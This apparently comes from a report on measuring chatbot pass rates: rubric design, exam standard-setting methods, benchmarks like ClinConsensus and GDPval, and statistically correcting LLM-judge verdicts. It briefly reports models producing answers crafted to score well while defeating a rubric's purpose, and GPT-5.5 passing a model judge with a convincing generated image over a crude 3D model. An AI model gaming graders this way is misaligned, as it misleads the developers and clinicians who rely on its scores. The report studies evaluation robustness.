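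The judges were small or are now outdated, and the researchers left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position bias. Still, the results suggest that comparison may have helped the lawyers in JudgmentBench notice real differences in analysis while also making them more responsive to length. Resistance to tone is useful for a pass mark but not sufficient, because a judge that gives a plain answer and a more assertive version of it the same 7 may be wrong to pass both.

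### Combining the two methods

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five experts both rate and compare paintings and found, as in JudgmentBench, that comparisons gave the more consistent order. It proposes combining the two methods, using comparisons to determine the order and ratings to place that order on a scale.

A judge can also use the rubric to compare two answers. According to *SoK*, a judge that did this on US law exams performed as well as one that scored each answer against the rubric. But a preference doesn't show which criteria either answer met, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

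*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) derives the rubric itself from preferences. It starts with 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred one answer to the other. A model lists 5 to 15 differences between the two answers in each pair. The method then merges these lists into about 20 general criteria, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion.

With the first version of these rubrics, judges predicted people's choices on new pairs 65.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68.6% after the researchers kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. For comparison, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing research reports agreed with each other only 71.4% of the time.

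Roy and colleagues also measured something close to a false pass. They had a model write answers designed to score at least 7 on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A customer service answer might fluently state a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30. A second model, which could not see the score, checked whether the answer did defeat the criterion's purpose. On average, 46.4% of the attacks succeeded. This fell to 36.0% after the researchers rewrote the criteria, for example by capping the score of answers with a particular fault.

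The rewritten rubrics predicted preferences no better than the originals (64.9% against 65.0%), so a developer who checked only preference accuracy would have missed the improvement. The exact success rates are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the cheats that the second model flagged, and because the researchers chose the score of 7 themselves.

A criterion taken from preferences can still have an absolute meaning, because a judge can check it on one answer alone. But the comparisons determine which criteria enter the rubric, and they can leave out essential ones. If no answer about a feverish baby mentions urgent care, a criterion requiring it never arises, because the answers do not differ on that point. If people prefer a warm answer that omits urgent care to a curt one that mentions it, the selection step may remove the criterion. Roy and colleagues therefore exclude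 safety floors and other rules meant to override preferences from the method's aims.

Related methods choose criteria even more directly for their ability to tell answers apart. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) looks for criteria that separate preferred answers from rejected ones, especially in close pairs. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a set of criteria only if a judge using it picks the same answer as people did. A criterion that both answers fail doesn't help to tell them apart, but it may be the reason to reject both.

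*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) avoids some of this loss by keeping the prewritten criteria and adding new ones from comparisons. It finds that rubrics written in advance tend to describe what an ideal answer contains and cover faults less. Comparing actual answers can reveal those faults. A health developer could show clinicians pairs of chatbot answers, ask what makes one worse, and add their reasons to the rubric.

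## How a pass mark is set and pass rates corrected

Even a rubric that clinicians have improved in this way does not include a pass mark. If an answer earns 60% of the points, the developer knows how much of the rubric it covered but not whether that is enough. Exam boards face the same problem, and researchers have proposed more than 30 ways to solve it, according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (2023).

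Some exam boards use a relative rule, such as failing the lowest tenth of candidates. A developer can't use such a rule to decide whether to release a chatbot, because it would pass 90% of the answers even if all of them were dangerous. *Standard setting* (2006) explains that an absolute standard does not depend on how the rest of the group performed. Three common ways to set one are the Angoff, borderline group and contrasting groups methods.

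### Imagining a barely acceptable answer

In the Angoff method, experts imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate the chance that this candidate would get each question right. Experts who find this hard can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get it right. Each expert's estimates add up to the score that expert expects from such a candidate. The pass mark is the average of these sums across the panel, as *Insights into the Angoff method* (2016) describes.

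Rubric criteria can take the place of exam questions when the test is of a chatbot. Suppose the rubric for the question about the feverish baby has three criteria, and two clinicians each imagine 100 barely acceptable answers.

| Criterion | Points | Clinician 1: answers that meet it | Clinician 2: answers that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek urgent care | 5 | 100 | 90 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 2 | 50 | 30 |
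| Uses plain language | 1 | 80 | 60 |
| Expected score | 8 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

Clinician 1's expected score is 5 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.80 = 6.8. The pass mark is the average of the two clinicians' expected scores, which is 6.25 out of 8, or 78%. An answer that tells the parent in plain language to seek urgent care, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores 6 and fails. The clinicians may not have intended that, so they should check the pass mark against some real answers before using it.

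The method gives every question its own pass mark, which can be lower for a harder question. Its main weakness is that the estimates are guesses. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* (2007) calls it practically impossible to estimate how often a minimally acceptable person would answer an item correctly. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* (2021) points out that experts may also picture quite different candidates. Discussion brings the experts' estimates closer together, but in one study cited in *Insights into the Angoff method*, it did not bring them closer to candidates' actual results. A larger panel makes the average more precise, but not necessarily correct. Simulations described in *Angoff anchor statements* (2017) favoured 15 judges.

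Clinician 2's estimate of 90 also implies that one in ten barely acceptable answers would leave out urgent care. *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking experts how important it is to know each item instead of how hard borderline candidates would find it. Both clinicians would probably treat urgent care as essential if asked that question.

### Judging real answers

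In the borderline group method, experts rate actual performances as fail, borderline or pass, and each performance also receives a checklist score. The pass mark is the average score of the borderline group. If clinicians rate five answers as borderline, and those answers score 45%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% on the rubric, the pass mark is 57%.

With this method, the experts don't have to imagine anything, but the pass mark may depend on very few answers. Without the answer that scored 70%, the mark would be 54%. A variant called borderline regression uses every answer by fitting a line between the experts' ratings and the scores. In *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method* (2021), both methods gave similar pass marks for 107 Korean medical students, and both marks were higher than one set by a relative rule.

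If answers that clinicians call borderline score anywhere from 20% to 90% on the rubric, it is missing much of what the clinicians care about, and no pass mark will work well.

In the contrasting groups method, experts sort performances into passes and fails, plot the distribution of scores in each group, and set the pass mark where the two curves cross. Suppose acceptable answers average 70% on the rubric and unacceptable ones 50%, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the groups are the same size, the curves cross at 60%.

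| How the developer chooses the pass mark | Pass mark | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves cross, groups of equal size | 60% | 16% | 16% |
| Curves cross, nine acceptable answers for every unacceptable one | 49% | 54% | 2% |
| Limit on the false pass rate | 66% | 5% | 36% |

When acceptable answers are nine times as common as unacceptable ones, the curves showing the number of answers at each score cross lower, at 49%. A pass mark there produces the fewest total errors, but it passes more than half of the unacceptable answers. A health developer would probably accept more false fails to lower the false pass rate, and someone has to decide how many.

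Some studies define the two groups by experience, without first having anyone judge the performances. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* (2025) compared clinicians who had performed a lung treatment more than five times with those who had done it fewer than five times. The crossing point then separates experienced people from novices, but an experienced person can still perform badly.

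Different methods can give different pass marks for the same exam. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* (2016) compared Angoff and borderline marks on a practical exam for doctors in training. The overall marks for senior trainees, 57% and 53%, did not differ significantly, but for junior trainees the Angoff marks were significantly lower than the borderline marks. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026) notes that a pass mark has no gold standard and depends on both the method and the panel. A developer can at least report how much the chatbot's pass rate changes between two reasonable marks.

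All three methods set a mark on a total score, so essential criteria still need a separate rule.

### Ten criteria out of thirty

*ClinConsensus* bases its pass mark on answers that physicians wrote. The benchmark contains 2,500 cases from Chinese clinical practice in 36 specialties. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria, each of which an answer either meets or does not.

To choose the pass mark, the researchers asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians graded the answers, which met 2,904 of the 8,550 criteria, or 10.19 per answer. The researchers rounded this to 10. If an answer meets s criteria, its score is

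score = max(0, s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 12 scores 3/21, or about 14%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. Unlike a pass or fail, the score shows how far an answer is above the mark.

The 11 models tested met, on average, between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their thresholded scores were only 17.8% to 32.9%. GPT-5.2 scored highest on both measures and Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that many answers meet scattered criteria but fewer than 10.

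However, most of the gap comes from the formula. An answer that meets 15 criteria is well above the pass mark, but it scores 29% on the thresholded measure and 50% on the ordinary one. GPT-5.2 met 15.6 criteria on average. If every one of its answers had met exactly that many, all would have passed, but its thresholded score would still have been only 32%, slightly below the 32.9% it received.

Counts of answers near the pass mark of 10 criteria are better evidence that models fall short. About 9% of answers met 8 or 9 criteria and so scored 0, and on 160 of the 2,500 cases no model reached 10. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, and 38.8% of the criteria on clinical content specific to the case. Even so, only about 1% of the answers that passed met no case-specific criteria.

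### What the physicians' average represents

*ClinConsensus* describes its pass mark as following the borderline group and contrasting groups methods. Like those methods, it uses real performances, but it omits the judgement they depend on, because nobody sorted the 285 answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones or picked out the borderline ones. The mark is the average of a single reference group, so it reflects how many of the criteria physicians typically covered, which may be more or less than a safe answer needs.

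The median physician answer met 9 criteria. At least half of the answers used to set the mark would therefore score 0, although nobody had judged them unacceptable. Even the lowest-scoring model met 11.9 criteria on average, more than the physicians did. The physicians may have written less and left out points they considered obvious.

An answer that meets 10 criteria can still be unsafe, because any 10 will do and no points are deducted for dangerous advice. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious different errors are, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

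The pass mark also comes from physicians' grades of the 285 answers, but GPT-5.1 graded the models, and it was stricter. On 82,500 verdicts about the models' answers, GPT-5.1 judged 36.9% of the criteria met, while two groups of physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% met. If GPT-5.1 is stricter by the same proportion on every answer, an answer that physicians credit with meeting 10 criteria would get about 7 from GPT-5.1 and score 0.

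The judges' agreement with physicians, measured by macro F1, does not reveal this problem.

| Judge | Agreement with physician group 1 | Agreement with physician group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two physician groups agreed with each other at an average macro F1 of 0.772, so GPT-5.1 looks about as good as a physician at grading, despite its strictness. The trained judge agreed with the physicians more closely than they agreed with each other. The researchers still used GPT-5.1 for the main results because it had not learned from their physicians' labels, and they consider the scores conservative because it is strict. Having GPT-5.1 regrade the physicians' 285 answers would put the pass mark and the models' scores on the same scale.

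The ranking of the models can't be used to choose the mark, because it hardly changes when the mark does. The researchers tried several marks between 6 and 16, and every resulting ranking correlated with the original at 0.96 or higher. The scores also come from unusually hard cases, because the researchers had removed those on which three earlier models met more than half of the criteria. They used the same mark for every case, although an answer may need to cover far more points in one case than in another.

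The researchers say that the score is not a pass or fail rule for clinical use, and that 10 is not a universal safety threshold. A true borderline group method would need little extra work. The physicians who graded the 285 answers could also label each one unacceptable, borderline or acceptable, and the average score of the borderline answers would be the pass mark.

### A professional's work as the standard

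Another way to avoid choosing a number is to compare the model's work with a professional's. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' deliverables with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

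Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models the researchers tested, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

This win rate is a pass rate if the developer sets the threshold at the professional's level. That is the right threshold for deciding whether a model can take over the work without loss of quality, but it may be too high or too low for other decisions. Patwardhan and colleagues do not include the possibility of a poor deliverable in their estimates of time and cost savings.

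To measure how far the win rate can be from the share of usable work, they also asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, and judged 23% to be better than the professional's work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If every winning deliverable was usable and 29% of the others were not, about 82% of its work was usable, roughly twice the win rate.

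A comparison becomes an absolute test if the graders also say whether the work is good enough. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* partly does this. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, and each includes a deliverable that met professional standards. A model succeeds if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's, which Scale Labs treats as equivalent to a reasonable client accepting it. The two conditions can differ, because a client may accept slightly worse work.

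GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of these projects but scored 84.9% on GDPval. The projects include 3D modelling and animation, which require specialist software, while GDPval consists of precisely specified office work. Both figures can be accurate for their own tasks, but neither can be used as a pass rate for health questions. An equivalent test of the health chatbot would compare its answers with clinicians' replies to the same questions, after other clinicians had confirmed that those replies were acceptable.

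GDPval's automated grader cannot yet replace the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71%. OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, which tests models on longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on v2 than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but that gain does not show whether the work was good enough.

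### From the judge's pass rate to the true rate

Once clinicians have defined what is acceptable, a developer can estimate a chatbot's true pass rate from an imperfect judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of unacceptable answers it fails. The false pass rate is 1 minus specificity.

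The judge's passes consist of acceptable answers that it correctly passed and unacceptable ones that it wrongly passed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, and it passes 66% of the health chatbot's answers. The true pass rate is (0.66 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.5, or 52%. Out of 1,000 answers, 520 are acceptable and the judge passes 468 of them. It also passes 192 of the 480 unacceptable ones, which brings the total to 660.

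With this judge, the observed pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%. If 97% of the chatbot's answers were acceptable, the judge would pass only 88.5%, because it would wrongly fail far more answers than it wrongly passed.

The formula corrects the pass rate but not the individual verdicts. In the example, 192 of the 660 answers that the judge passed are still unacceptable, and the developer does not know which ones.

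### How much uncertainty the correction adds

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that clinicians have labelled, and errors in these estimates carry over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ acceptable answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ unacceptable ones. The denominator is 0.25 in the example, so it multiplies the variance by four. For a judge close to chance, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected rate becomes almost useless.

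The table applies the formula to the example, with clinicians labelling 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers. The last row shows the result if the developer instead had clinicians label 200 randomly chosen answers and did not use the judge.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on 1,000 answers, uncorrected | 66% | ±3 points |
| Judge's verdicts on 1,000 answers, corrected | 52% | ±13 points |
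| Judge's verdicts on unlimited answers, corrected | 52% | ±11 points |
| Clinicians' labels on 200 random answers, no judge | 52% | ±7 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin, but its interval does not include the true rate. Running the judge on more answers hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. In this example, the developer would do better to use the clinicians' labels directly.

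Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% even when the true pass rate is 50%, where the judge helps most. The requirement rises as the true pass rate moves towards 0% or 100%. For a chatbot with 97% acceptable answers, both would have to be about 97%, because little variation is left for the judge to help measure.

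They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes by estimating how often each of six models beat its opponents. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed nearly all of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But none of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough to do better than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. Both tests used preferences, so they support the correction's statistics but do not show how well a judge recognises acceptable answers.

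Choosing which answers to label can reduce the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about 10 acceptable and 10 unacceptable answers to roughly estimate the judge's errors, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the health example, that means about three unacceptable answers for every two acceptable ones.

### Reusing the labels

The correction is more worthwhile when a developer can use the same labels for many versions of a chatbot. The formula still works when a new version produces a different share of acceptable answers, but simply subtracting the average gap between the judge and the clinicians does not. In the example, the judge's pass rate was 14 points too high. If a new version raises the true rate to 80%, the judge will also pass 80%. The formula would then give the correct rate of 80%, while subtracting 14 points would give 66%.

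The formula requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, but they may change if the new version of the chatbot makes different mistakes. Suppose the new version's unacceptable answers are more convincing and specificity falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the true rate is still 52%, the judge will pass 70.8% of the answers. Correcting with the old specificity gives about 62%, so the chatbot appears to have improved by about 10 points when it has not improved.

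In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), Center for AI Safety researchers built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers tuned its pass mark on four earlier models so that its overall pass rate roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used the judge on two newer models.

| | Human evaluators | Model judge |
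|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well (its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90), but its false pass rate had risen sharply. On the earlier models it passed only about 3% of all projects, so it can't have passed much more than 3% of the unacceptable ones. On GPT-5.5's work it must have passed at least 12% of the unacceptable projects, even if it also passed every acceptable one.

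Correcting GPT-5.5's 17.9% pass rate with the judge's error rates on earlier models would not have helped. The judge had given those models so few false passes that nearly all of GPT-5.5's passes would have counted as genuine, and the corrected rate would have been about 18% or higher.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the judge's difficulty with professional software. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that looked only at the picture would miss this. Similarly, a new version of a health chatbot could write more fluently but still give wrong doses. Before relying on the old error rates, the developer should have clinicians label a fresh sample of the new version's answers, including some that the judge passed.
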